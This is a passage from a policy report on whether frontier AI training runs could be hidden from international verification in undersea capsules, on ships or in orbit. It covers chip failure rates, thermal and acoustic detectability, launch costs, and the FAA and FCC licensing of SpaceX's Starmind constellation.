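Connecting the chips would be harder. In one reference design, a cluster of only 8,192 GPUs needs 292 network switches. Copper cables between racks reach about 3 meters and the usual optical cables about 50, so engineers would have to pack the equipment tightly. Teague and colleagues think a determined operator with enough money could solve this.

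They consider maintenance the main obstacle. On land, technicians unplug and reseat the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light, clean dust off optical fibers and replace dead chips. They can't do this inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. Each capsule would hold 1,000 to 1,300 H100s, and at the failure rate Meta experienced while training Llama 3.1, one chip per capsule would fail every three or four days. Raising a capsule to replace that chip would idle the rest of its chips. Microsoft needed a full day and unusually calm seas to bring up its single capsule off Orkney.

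Meta's own account of the 419 interruptions in that run makes the problem look less serious at first. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, but the cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Only three interruptions needed significant work by staff, and software handled the rest. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance achieved 97% useful time over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

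But automatic recovery requires working machines to switch to. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training on a small cluster of 60 servers with eight GPUs each, plus four spare servers. When one of the 60 failed, the team swapped in a spare and restarted training from the last saved copy of the model. Technicians on land can repair a failed server and return it to the reserve, but a reserve on the seabed would shrink with each failure because no one could make repairs there.

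How much this matters depends on how long the cluster has to work. At the rate Meta reported, a 29-day run on 100,000 H100s would have about 1,370 interruptions, about 1,070 of them caused by hardware. Even if every hardware fault permanently disabled a server with eight chips, the cluster would lose less than 9% of its chips by the end. That probably overstates the damage from most faults, since restarting a server often clears them. But one failed network switch could cut off many servers, and Meta's count leaves out faults that slowed training without stopping it. A single run of that length might be possible without repairs if the operator had installed enough spare chips and network links. Teague and colleagues accept that a rich state could do this, but expect a severe delay.

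Chip failures would be a much bigger problem for a cluster meant to last for years. At the 9% yearly chip failure rate implied by Meta's figures, fewer than half of the eight-chip servers would still have all their chips working after one year, and only about 22% after two. This is a serious drawback for a state that wants to develop a series of models.

The best counterargument comes from Project Natick, Microsoft's underwater data center off Orkney. DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that 6 of its 855 servers failed in 25 months, compared with 8 of 135 in a similar group on land. That is about one-eighth the failure rate. Microsoft's researchers think it helped that the servers were kept in nitrogen, which corrodes equipment less than oxygen does, and that nobody was there to bump into them. If the failure rate of GPUs fell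 as much, about 83% of the eight-chip servers would still be intact after two years.

It is doubtful that Natick's reliability gains would carry over to GPU clusters. Natick recorded so few failures that its true advantage could be anything from about threefold to more than twentyfold. More importantly, it had no GPUs. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that GPU servers fail at rates "orders of magnitude higher" than ordinary cloud servers, and nitrogen would not prevent failures caused by heavy loads or faulty manufacturing. Teague and colleagues add that a less corrosive atmosphere does not prevent failures in optical connections, although a sealed capsule might at least keep dust out of them. Nobody has published results from a large GPU cluster in a sealed capsule, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

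Teague and colleagues conclude that a training run on this scale is technically possible under the sea, but only for a wealthy state that values secrecy more than cost or speed.

### What each detection method can see

A cluster turns almost all its electricity into heat, which would warm the water around it. Teague and colleagues estimate the effect with a simple formula:

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

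In a calm lake, 150 megawatts of heat would warm the water by about 0.7°C. In summer, when a warm surface layer mixes little with the colder water below, the rise could reach 2.4°C, which a satellite might detect. Off an open coast, currents would usually spread the heat until the change at the surface was smaller than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. Landsat-8's thermal images also have a resolution of only 100 meters, and clouds often block the view.

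Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant as far as 100 kilometers away, but that plant produces about 5,900 megawatts and releases the water at the surface. Highlander's engineering contractor has reported warming of less than 1°C near the much smaller Hainan site, according to Kshetri.

Sound is a little more useful for detection. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply, which is 100 or 120 hertz. Teague and colleagues estimate that the whole cluster would produce 127 to 147 decibels at one meter on the underwater scale, compared with about 156 for an offshore wind turbine. An underwater microphone would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers to pick up the cluster. Since territorial waters extend 22 kilometers from the coast, foreign inspectors would need the host state's consent or have to place sensors there secretly. The US Navy's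 long-range listening network would not help, because it depends on a deep layer of the ocean that carries sound over great distances, and the existing undersea data centers are in shallow water.

Hearing a hum also would not prove much, because ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same sound. To identify a data center, inspectors would probably need sonar images of the seabed. A small underwater robot could cover a site of a few hectares in a modest number of passes, but an alert host would notice it, so a treaty would have to allow such surveys explicitly. A state's refusal to accept them would itself be a reason for suspicion.

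Optical and radar satellites cannot see capsules 30 meters down. Their value is in watching construction, which Teague and colleagues consider much easier to detect than operation. They offer two places to look:

- Shipyards. Only about 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, and Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 yards worldwide could make suitable capsules. Analysts already use satellite images to follow submarine construction.
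- Cable ships. The world has about 60, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables that a large cluster needs. They normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help find ships that have switched off their transponders.

The cable ships are probably the more dependable sign. The number of submarine builders is only a rough guide, since a capsule at 35 meters has to withstand far less pressure than a military submarine. Teague and colleagues also warn that more yards could learn to make capsules if the industry grew. Neither sign would help if a state had finished construction before monitoring began, or if the work looked like an ordinary commercial project. Repeated visits by repair ships might still reveal the site, though fewer visits would be needed if the operator was willing to leave failed servers unrepaired.

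Heat and noise will also become weaker clues as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, computing capacity that needs 150 megawatts today would need less than 60 in two years.

Other methods depend less on where the cluster is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says inspectors and satellites would probably struggle with underwater sites, but argues that whistleblower programs and chain-of-custody records, which track each chip from owner to owner, could still work. A secret undersea cluster would need chip buyers, shipbuilders, cable crews and AI researchers, and any of them might reveal it.

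Teague and colleagues think a state trying to evade a treaty would more likely hide its cluster on land than under the sea, either underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building. Technicians could reach the machines there, and construction would not require a fleet of specialized ships. A land site might be easier to detect once it was running, but they expect the difficulty of hiding construction at sea to outweigh that. Undersea sites therefore deserve some monitoring, but this should not take much effort away from searching on land and tracking chips.

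### Ships and barges on the high seas

Teague and colleagues did not study floating clusters, and their conclusion does not directly apply to ships. A ship can carry technicians and spare parts, which removes the main obstacle to training under the sea. But it stays on the surface, where satellites can see it.

Shipbuilders already have designs of roughly the right size. ABS (2026), an American classification society, has given "approval in principle" to a 200-megawatt floating data center designed by South Korea's Samsung Heavy Industries. That much power could run 100,000 H100s. This approval covers only the basic concept, and ABS is still reviewing a smaller 50-megawatt design in detail.

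Most of the projects closest to construction would stay in port. Kshetri reports that Singapore's Keppel has begun building a four-story floating data center that should open in 2028. Bureau Veritas' *Seatrium's Floating Data Center* describes a 30-megawatt barge with no engine, moored to a jetty. A Japanese group led by the shipping line NYK also plans to start in ports. It sees access, telecommunications and independent power as significant technical challenges farther offshore, according to MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026).

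#### Motion

Nobody has published evidence on how well a large training cluster works on a moving ship. Ships have carried computers for decades, but not tens of thousands of GPUs joined by optical connections that fail often even on land. Rolling and engine vibration could loosen those connections or strain the pipes of a liquid-cooling system. Samsung Heavy Industries and the server maker Supermicro have agreed to test whether AI servers can run reliably on water, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Heavy Industries recruits Greek shipowner and Supermicro*. Their agreement suggests that the industry does not consider the matter settled.

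A test in Yokohama will provide some data. It has run servers in shipping containers on a floating platform since 2025 and will continue until March 2027. But a platform in a sheltered harbor moves much less than a ship in an ocean storm.

#### Visibility

International rules require most large ships to broadcast their identity and position, and radar satellites can detect a large ship even if it isn't broadcasting. Any navy may also approach a ship on the high seas and listen, whereas territorial waters protect a cluster near the coast from foreign navies doing this.

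A data center ship would be hard to identify from above because it might look much like a tanker or a floating power plant. Its power use would be a better clue. A large ship at rest normally needs a few megawatts, while this one would generate 150 megawatts for weeks while stationary. Its hot exhaust might show up on infrared satellites, some of which have a resolution of 3.5 meters. Those satellites are poorly suited to measuring sea temperature, but engine exhaust is easier to detect. This is an inference from how the sensors work. No public study has tested whether analysts could pick out such a ship among the thousands of others at sea, or how long it would take.

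Smaller floating units would raise different problems for verifiers. The Scottish company Mocean plans wave- and solar-powered units that sit low in the water. Its chief executive told The Wall Street Journal that they "would basically be invisible", meaning to people on shore, TechSpot reports. Each unit would supply 500 kilowatts to 1 megawatt and connect by satellite, according to Aberdeen Renewables' *Mocean Energy targets growing AI data centre market*. At that output, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need at least 150 units. Mocean intends them mainly for inference, not training.

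#### Data links

The ship that MOL and Kinetics plan would use undersea cables and internet exchanges on land, according to TechRadar's *Remember the doomed AI nation ship*. A ship connected this way is tied to one place and depends on the states where its cables come ashore. A company serving many customers would want such a connection, or at least a lot of satellite capacity.

Training on a single ship needs much less data traffic. The 15.6 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1 405B would be roughly 60 terabytes as text, which fits on a few hard drives. The finished model is about 810 gigabytes and would take 18 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Verifiers therefore could not count on heavy data traffic to reveal a training run, though they might notice the traffic if the operator later served customers from the ship.

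#### Port calls

A shipyard or port would have to install about 12,500 servers with eight chips each, along with the network, cooling and power equipment. The country where this happens could inspect the ship before it leaves, even if the ship flies another country's flag. More yards could probably do this work than could build undersea capsules, because the ship can use an ordinary hull, but nobody has published a count of yards able to fit out a 150-megawatt data center.

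Classification societies would also know about the project if the owner sought their approval. ABS's *Offshore Data Centers* offers certification for power modules and cooling units as well as the vessel, so ABS's files could show how much computing capacity the ship was built to hold. Those reviews are for safety, and no AI regulator is known to receive them.

A ship could carry enough food and fuel for a 29-day run. During the 290-day run on 10,000 H100s, it would need more food and probably a new crew. It would have to visit a port or meet supply boats, and each crew change would send ashore people who knew what was on board.

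## Whether frontier models can be trained in orbit

Unlike a data center ship, a satellite can't carry technicians, return to port, or use surrounding air or water for cooling. But it gets almost constant sunlight and needs no land or grid connection. SpaceX, Google, Blue Origin and several startups are planning orbital data centers, according to El Español's *Startups con más de 800 millones invertidos compiten con Musk y Bezos* (2026).

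### What has flown so far

Training in orbit has already happened on a tiny scale. In 2025, the American startup Starcloud launched Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram test satellite carrying one H100 chip. The company used it to train NanoGPT, a toy language model, on the works of Shakespeare. At 40% utilization, the chip would need about 7,900 years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 working satellites when Forethought surveyed the field in May 2026, and its operators had run Alibaba's Qwen3 model on them. The operators put the satellites' combined speed at 5 × 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of two or three H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. Even if later launches had multiplied the computing in orbit a hundredfold, it would equal only a few hundred H100s, while the Colossus 2 data center has the equivalent of 1.11 million.

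Google has tested chips and laser links on the ground for its Project Suncatcher and plans to launch prototype satellites in 2027, according to *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal*. SpaceX's planned Starmind constellation, which US regulators licensed in November, would be much larger, with up to a million satellites. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) puts their total power at 120 gigawatts, or 120 kilowatts each.

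Clusters on land use 1.5 kilowatts per H100. At that rate, one such satellite could run about 80 H100s, and a cluster of 100,000 would take 1,250 satellites. Each would be 70 to 75 meters across, based on the dimensions in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026).

### Power from constant sunlight

Most of these plans use a dawn-dusk orbit, in which a satellite follows the line between day and night and rarely enters Earth's shadow. Forethought assumes the satellite's panels produce power 95% of the time. A panel there collects three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on land, and the satellite doesn't need the days of battery storage that make off-grid solar power expensive.

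Traditional space solar cells last for decades but cost $50 to $100 per watt. SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites use ordinary silicon cells at $0.20 to $0.50 per watt, which wear out faster under radiation. Forethought assumes that they lose 8% of their output each year, leaving 66% after five years. To guarantee one kilowatt at the end of that time, an operator has to launch

1 kW ÷ (0.66 × 0.95) = 1.6 kW of panels

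A 150-megawatt cluster in orbit would need 240 megawatts of panels. If built like the arrays on the newest Starlink satellites, the panels would cover about 1.2 square kilometers and weigh 2,600 tonnes. An equivalent system on land, without gas backup, would need almost 700 megawatts of panels.

### Getting rid of the heat

In a vacuum, heat can leave a satellite only as infrared radiation. Pumps carry it from the chips to large flat panels, which radiate from both sides. The panels also absorb some heat, both from the sun and from Earth. Forethought calculates the net heat that one square meter of panel sheds as

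P = 2εσT⁴ − αS − αF(AS + σT_E⁴)

Here ε is how well the surface emits infrared (0.92 for a white space paint), σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and T is the panel's temperature in kelvins. α is the share of sunlight the paint absorbs (0.09), and S is the strength of sunlight in orbit (1,366 watts per square meter). F is the fraction of the panel's view that Earth fills (0.25), A is the share of sunlight Earth reflects (0.3), and T_E is Earth's temperature as seen from space (253 kelvins).

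At 20°C, the radiator panel emits 770 watts per square meter and absorbs 137, so it sheds a net 633 watts per square meter. A 150-megawatt cluster would then need about 0.24 square kilometers of radiators, a fifth of the area of its solar panels.

Forethought's formula uses the paint's low absorption rate for sunlight for Earth's infrared too, but a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. Correcting this small error lowers the result to about 585 watts. An operator could recover more than this loss by keeping the panels edge-on to the sun, which the formula does not include.

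Hotter panels shed much more heat, because emission rises with the fourth power of temperature. Net emission is 866 watts at 40°C and 1,485 watts at 80°C. However, the chips limit how hot the panels can run. They slow down automatically at around 83 to 85°C, and the coolant has to be cooler than the chips, so its practical maximum is about 40 to 60°C.

Weight is a bigger concern than area. The International Space Station's radiators, a 1990s design, shed about 13 watts per kilogram, and at that rate the cluster's radiators would weigh 11,500 tonnes. Forethought estimates that carbon-fiber panels could shed 175 watts per kilogram, pipes and pumps included, which would cut the weight to about 860 tonnes. NASA's ground tests of similar materials imply roughly 90. Nobody has flown such radiators on the scale of a data center, but the physics does not rule them out.

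### Radiation damage and failed chips

Radiation gradually damages chips. A chip orbiting at 550 kilometers behind a centimeter of aluminum would absorb about 750 rads (a unit of radiation dose) in five years. Google tested its Trillium AI chip in a proton beam. The memory began to behave abnormally at 2,000 rads, but the chip had no permanent faults at up to 15,000. NASA has tested Nvidia GPUs to 6,000 rads without a permanent failure.

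These tests involved few chips, and the result depends heavily on altitude. At 800 kilometers the yearly dose is 1,000 to 2,000 rads, so memory problems could start within a year or two. Starmind's orbits extend to 1,002 kilometers, and SpaceX's layout puts nearly all of the satellites above 600 (Canales, 2026, *Starmind*). The higher satellites would need thicker shielding.

Radiation also flips bits in memory. An H100 in low orbit would have hundreds of flips a day, but its error-correcting codes would repair nearly all of them. Forethought estimates that each chip would have 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable errors a year. For 100,000 chips, that is 3 to 27 errors a day, each of which could force a restart from a saved copy of the model. At the rate Meta reported, a cluster of that size on land would already have about 48 interruptions a day, so radiation would make training less efficient without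 preventing it. An undetected error could be worse, because it could corrupt the model. Forethought expects this to be manageable but notes that there is little data.

Failed chips are a larger cost, because nobody can replace them. At the 9% yearly failure rate from Meta's cluster, which Forethought also uses, the share of chips lost after five years would be

1 − 0.91⁵ = 38%

Forethought accounts for this by adding 38% to the cost of launch and of all hardware except chips. This is cautious, since an average of about 80% of the satellites' chips would be working over the five years, and 25% more hardware would make up for the loss. But the failure rate in orbit is unknown. Launch vibration and radiation could raise it, and a failed pump or pointing system could disable all 80 chips on a satellite at once.

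As on the seabed, a single training run would suffer much less, losing about 7% of its chips even over 290 days.

### Why training is harder than inference

*Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, lists training among the best early uses of orbital computing. But Forethought and the consultancy Bain expect orbital data centers to do mostly inference at first.

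NSDPI disagrees with Forethought and Bain because the two sides are considering different delays. NSDPI points out that a training run can tolerate a slow connection to the ground, since no customer is waiting for an answer. Forethought and Bain are concerned with the connections among the chips. One satellite can answer an inference request without help from the others, but in ordinary training the chips must combine their results, called gradients, after every step.

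In a large cluster on land, each H100 typically has its own network connection of 400 gigabits per second, so 80 H100s have a total of 32,000 gigabits per second. Today's commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometers. Over the fastest of these links, each 200-gigabyte exchange for a model with 100 billion parameters would take 16 seconds. If the chips computed for 10 seconds between exchanges, they would be idle about 60% of the time.

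Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A satellite with 80 H100s would have 6.4 terabytes of fast memory, enough for at most 400 billion parameters. An operator would have to divide a larger model among several satellites, which would then exchange data many times within each training step.

DiLoCo would remove most of the idle time, because the satellites would exchange data only once every few hundred steps. But if every satellite trained its own copy of the model, the operator would have to average 1,250 copies. The INTELLECT-1 run averaged at most 14, and nobody has shown how much less efficiently a model would learn if more than a thousand copies were averaged.

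### Close formations and docked modules

Flying satellites close together can reduce the number of copies. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so a nearby receiver catches more of its light and can read a faster signal. Google's Suncatcher design would place satellites a few hundred meters apart and link them with equipment like that used for optical fiber on land. Google expects 1,000 to 2,000 gigabits per second from each pair of transceivers, and has reached 800 gigabits per second in each direction in a bench test. At the expected speeds, the same exchange of gradients would take about one or two seconds, and the chips would be idle 7% to 14% of the time.

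Google's example formation has 81 satellites, so 1,250 satellites would make about 15 formations. Each formation could train one copy of the model and exchange updates with the others over ordinary laser links. INTELLECT-1 used a similar number of copies. Forethought's doubts about training in orbit therefore apply mainly to scattered satellites. However, nobody has flown a formation like Google's. The satellites would have to avoid colliding while keeping their lasers aligned, and a spacing of a few hundred meters leaves little room for satellites that are 70 meters across.

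Starcloud has proposed the other design, a central spine with a huge solar array. Rockets would deliver computing modules of about 40 megawatts each to the spine, and four modules would be enough for 100,000 H100s. Cables would connect the chips, so training would work much as it does in a data center on land.

The difficulty is construction, since nobody has assembled anything like this in orbit. The International Space Station took more than a decade to build and generates a small fraction of a megawatt. NSDPI adds that solar arrays kilometers long would tend to sway, making debris harder to dodge, and that one failure could disable the whole station. Starcloud has also filed plans for a constellation of about 80,000 separate satellites.

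### Launches per gigawatt

Forethought's slow scenario gives a way to estimate how many launches all this would take. In 2031, a fleet of 18 Starships, SpaceX's largest rocket, flies every six days:

18 × 365 ÷ 6 = 1,095 launches

These launches carry about 4 gigawatts of computing, so one gigawatt takes about 274 launches, or about 41,000 tonnes at 150 tonnes per launch. The 150 megawatts needed for 100,000 H100s would take 41 launches, or 62 if Starship carried only 100 tonnes per launch.

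Other estimates are lower. Forethought's fast scenario has more than 10,000 launches for up to 100 gigawatts, or around 100 launches per gigawatt. Bain estimates that a gigawatt would take roughly 1,000 launches of SpaceX's much smaller Falcon 9, which carries at most 22 tonnes. That implies a weight of at most 22,000 tonnes per gigawatt, about half of Forethought's figure.

Bain estimates that 150 Falcon 9 launches could put the whole 150-megawatt cluster in orbit, fewer than the roughly 165 that SpaceX carried out in 2025. The launches would cost about $10 billion at list price. An orbital cluster of this size therefore doesn't require Starship, though launching it on Falcon 9 would cost about three times as much as the chips.

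### Forethought's cost estimate

Forethought compares the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years on land and in orbit.

| Location | Main assumptions | Five-year cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Land | power from the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Land | off-grid, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Land | off-grid, solar and batteries | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit | launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
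| Orbit | launch at $100 per kg, 17% lighter hardware | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit | launch at $50 per kg, 54% lighter hardware | $30.3 billion |

Every row includes $25.6 billion for computing hardware. Forethought spreads the cost of buildings and power plants on land over 20 years, while satellites last only five. The operator of an orbital data center pays nothing for electricity, staff or land after launch.

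Forethought put the launch price at about $1,500 per kilogram when it published these figures in May 2026. At that price, lifting 41,000 tonnes would cost about $62 billion, more than the total five-year cost of a gigawatt data center on land. The orbital rows are based on launch costs falling by a factor of 6 to 30, but they are compared with today's data centers on land.

### Why other estimates are higher

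Computing in orbit costs roughly 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as on land, according to four independent cost models that Canales reviewed in late 2026. The consultancy BCG estimates that it costs 2.5 to 3 times as much today, falling to about 1.5 times over the next decade.

The estimates differ partly because they include different costs. The space engineer Andrew McCalip's online calculator leaves out chips, which cost about the same in orbit as on land. At its default settings, a gigawatt costs $42.4 billion in orbit, almost three times as much as on land. Adding Forethought's $25.6 billion for computing hardware to both figures lowers the ratio to about 1.7.

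NSDPI used McCalip's calculator with less favorable inputs and got $135.6 billion in orbit against $16.6 billion on land, again without chips. Launch at $1,600 per kilogram explains a large part of this, but even at $1 per kilogram the orbital figure is $58.9 billion. The difference between the two results shows how much weight NSDPI assumes:

($135.6 billion − $58.9 billion) ÷ $1,599 per kg = 48,000 tonnes

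That is close to the 41,000 tonnes an operator would have to launch in Forethought's slow scenario, but the two estimates differ on the price of the satellites. NSDPI uses $22 per watt, based on a current Starlink model, and assumes that the panels are in sunlight only 60% of the time. In Forethought's $100 scenario, launch and everything else except the computing hardware cost a total of $9.40 per watt.

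NSDPI's assumption about sunlight is too pessimistic for a dawn-dusk orbit. Assuming sunlight 95% of the time would cut the $58.9 billion estimate to about $37 billion, still more than twice the figure for land. The remaining difference depends on whether a company can mass-produce these satellites for a few dollars per watt. SpaceX launched about 2,500 Starlink satellites in 2025, so it can build satellites in volume, but no factory yet makes satellites that carry dense racks of AI chips and the radiators needed to cool them. Until one does, Canales's range is a better guide than Forethought's $35.0 billion.

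The premium might not matter to a government or company that wanted one cluster regardless of cost. Scaled down to 150 megawatts, Forethought's $250 scenario comes to about $7 billion, and NSDPI's inputs give about $24 billion, including chips.

### Starship in late 2026

Starship has two stages, a booster and an upper stage called Ship, and SpaceX wants to reuse both. Forethought assumes a complete rocket costs $90 million to build. A launch would cost about $475 per kilogram if SpaceX threw the rocket away after one flight, about $93 if each stage flew ten times, and about $51 if each flew 25 times. Typical Falcon 9 boosters have flown about 15 times, but SpaceX has never reused that rocket's upper stage.

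Starship first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, on its 14th flight, and released 26 Starlink satellites. One of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early, and the mission was shorter than planned, according to Boyle (2026) in *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*.

The 15th flight, on November 13, released another 26. After 22 and a half hours, Ship returned to Texas, where the launch tower's mechanical arms caught it for the first time (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower*, 2026). The booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico after a low-fuel alarm, according to *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (Wall, 2026).

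*The Launch-Price Paradox* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) notes that SpaceX lists Falcon 9 at about $3,175 per kilogram but has published no price for Starship. Voyager Technologies, which is developing a space station, has disclosed that it will pay $90 million for a single Starship launch, according to Live in the Future. That is $600 per kilogram if the rocket carries 150 tonnes, or $900 if it carries 100. At the same price per launch, an outside customer would spend $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion on the 41 to 62 launches needed to put 100,000 H100s in orbit, more than the chips themselves cost. SpaceX would pay only its own costs, which could be far lower once it reuses both stages.

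In Forethought's fast scenario, Starship starts carrying Starlink satellites in 2026, which has now happened, and flies repeatedly with little refurbishment by 2027. In the slow scenario, it doesn't reach that level of reuse until mid-2030. Wall reports that SpaceX is aiming for 10,000 launches a year by 2030. By mid-November 2026, the company had reflown two boosters, neither quickly, and had not yet reflown a Ship, the upper stage.

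## Launch, spectrum and ground-station licenses

A US company needs several permissions before it can operate satellites carrying AI chips. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses the launch, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the satellites' use of radio frequencies. The FCC also sends details of the frequencies to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates their use among countries. If the satellites communicate with ground stations or customers in other countries, regulators there must also approve.

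| Approval | What officials check | What they can refuse or withdraw | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch license and payload review | public safety, insurance, national security, foreign policy | this launch and later ones | FAA |
| Radio license | interference, debris, deployment dates | use of the frequencies | FCC |
| ITU filing | fit with international frequency rules, conflicts with earlier filings | international recognition of the frequencies | member states |
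| Landing rights and ground-station permits | interference, and often ownership, security and data rules | antennas, user terminals, local sales | each country's regulator and police |

### The launch license and payload review

The FAA's main concern is the safety of people near the launch site and under the flight path. An applicant must show that the expected number of public casualties is at most one per 10,000 launches.

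The FAA also reviews the payload. It checks that the satellite's owner has every other license it needs, and it asks other departments whether the launch would harm national security or foreign policy, or conflict with the country's treaty obligations. The applicant has to describe what the satellite will do during its life and how it encrypts data. The FAA does not review anything the FCC regulates, but the FCC does not regulate computing. The FAA could therefore probably block the launch of an AI cluster on national security grounds if the Defense Department objected to the cluster's purpose. No such refusal is publicly known.

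The FAA has stretched the payload review before. In 2016 it used the review to examine a plan by the company Moon Express to land a spacecraft on the Moon, although no US agency had clear authority over what a private company did there. The FAA approved the plan after Moon Express volunteered extra information.

The FAA's payload review comes too early to control AI training. The FAA has no authority over what a satellite does in orbit, so an operator could describe its satellites as inference machines and upload training software a month after launch. The FAA can also approve a class of similar payloads together, so one decision could cover thousands of satellites.

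The FAA can fine a company or suspend its license. In September 2024 it proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 over two launches the previous year, a trivial sum for the company. Grounding a rocket is more disruptive. After a Starship broke up in January 2025, SpaceX had to wait about six weeks for permission to fly the next one.

### The ceiling on Starship launches

Environmental reviews limit how often Starship may fly from each site. The reviews that US agencies had completed by early 2026 cover 25 launches a year from Starbase in Texas, 44 from Pad 39A at Kennedy Space Center and 76 from Space Launch Complex 37 at Cape Canaveral:

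25 + 44 + 76 = 145 launches a year

The FAA's approval for Pad 39A came around the time SpaceX applied for its Starmind constellation, according to KeepTrack's *FAA Approves Starship Launches from LC-39A, FCC Accepts Orbital Data Center Filing*. At about 274 launches per gigawatt, the figure from Forethought's slow scenario, the ceiling works out to

145 ÷ 274 = 0.53 gigawatts a year

That is enough launches to put three clusters of 100,000 H100s in orbit each year, so it would not prevent frontier training there. One cluster would take 41 launches over about 15 weeks, which would give the US government time to halt the project partway through.

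Starmind could not fit under the ceiling. Its first 100,000 satellites, at 120 kilowatts each, would total 12 gigawatts and take about 23 years to launch. Even at 100 launches per gigawatt, as in Forethought's fast scenario, launching them would take more than eight years and leave no Starship launches for anything else.

The US government can easily raise its limits on launches. Until May 2025, the FAA allowed only five Starship launches a year from Texas. That August, President Trump ordered the Transportation Department to speed up environmental reviews of launches, or drop them where the law allowed. A future government could use the same reviews to slow an orbital computing project, but it would have to justify the limit by noise, wildlife or closed airspace, and a court could strike down a limit whose real purpose was to restrict AI.

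### What the FCC approved for Starmind

SpaceX applied to the FCC on January 30, 2026. The notice seeking comment on the application (FCC, 2026) quotes the company as calling its plan a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses all the energy of its star. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), which answered critics in March, gave a more practical reason, the "surging demand for AI computing capacity".

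On November 25 the FCC approved up to a million SpaceX satellites in order DA 26-1273. It postponed a decision on SpaceX's request to dispose of some satellites by means other than letting them burn up in the atmosphere, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. SpaceX had also asked for altitudes of up to 2,000 kilometers, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026), but the FCC approved only up to 1,002.

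The satellites will communicate mainly by laser. CircleID reports that SpaceX may use two radio bands only as a backup and for emergency tracking and control. The company must stop any transmission that causes harmful interference, and it must accept interference from others. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) reports that radio may also supplement the lasers between satellites. The narrower version is probably right, because CircleID and EconoTimes agree on it and give the exact frequencies.

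The deadlines are generous. SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists them:

- one satellite by November 25, 2033
- 10% of the total by the same date in 2035
- 50% by 2038
- the rest by 2040

The 15-year license period begins when SpaceX certifies that the first satellite works. The astrophysicist Adam Becker told the Associated Press that SpaceX's plan was "a fantasy" (Grantham-Philips 2026, *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers*). But SpaceX could fall far short of its plan and still have enough satellites for frontier training, because 100,000 H100s would need only 1,250 satellites, or one in 800 of those approved.

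The penalty for missing a satellite deployment deadline may be small. Amazon had to have 1,616 satellites of its internet network, Leo, in orbit by July 30, 2026. *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment* (Stan, 2026) reports that the FCC waived the deadline but suspended the network's priority in using its frequencies until March 2028. The same penalty would hardly affect Starmind, whose radio links already have no protection from interference.

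#### Does any condition concern computing?

SpacePolicyOnline, CircleID, Newsweek and EconoTimes report conditions on radio interference, deployment, disposal and reporting. None of the conditions they report concerns what the satellites compute or for whom.

The FCC would also have had trouble justifying a condition on AI. Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the application, citing concerns that included collisions, debris and harm to astronomy. The Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, asked the FCC to consider pollution from launches and from satellites burning up. The astronomers argued that the FCC should weigh effects on the environment and astronomy because no other licensing agency could. The FCC replied that such effects were outside its jurisdiction, SpacePolicyOnline reports. A request for the FCC to examine training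 runs would rest on the same argument and would probably get the same answer.

The FCC has also been removing conditions. In July 2026 it simplified its satellite licensing rules, to wide praise from the space industry, according to Breaking Defense (2026). *Carr Defends Satellite Licensing Order* (Neenan, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties wanted the plan stopped and that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, defended it. At the end of September the FCC exempted space activities from certain federal environmental rules, according to *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum* (Jewett, 2026).

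One condition could still help an AI regulator roughly estimate the constellation's computing capacity. Every January 1 and July 1, SpaceX must report how many satellites it has deployed, how many communicated with Earth during the period and how many it has removed from service, according to Newsweek. The regulator could multiply the number in service by 80 H100s per satellite. Few data centers on land publish anything comparable. The reports would not show whether the satellites were training a model or answering customers' queries.

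According to Breaking Defense, the FCC does not license satellites owned by the Defense Department, although companies that sell services to the military do need a license. A cluster owned by the department would therefore not appear in any FCC report.

### What happened when a company ignored the FCC

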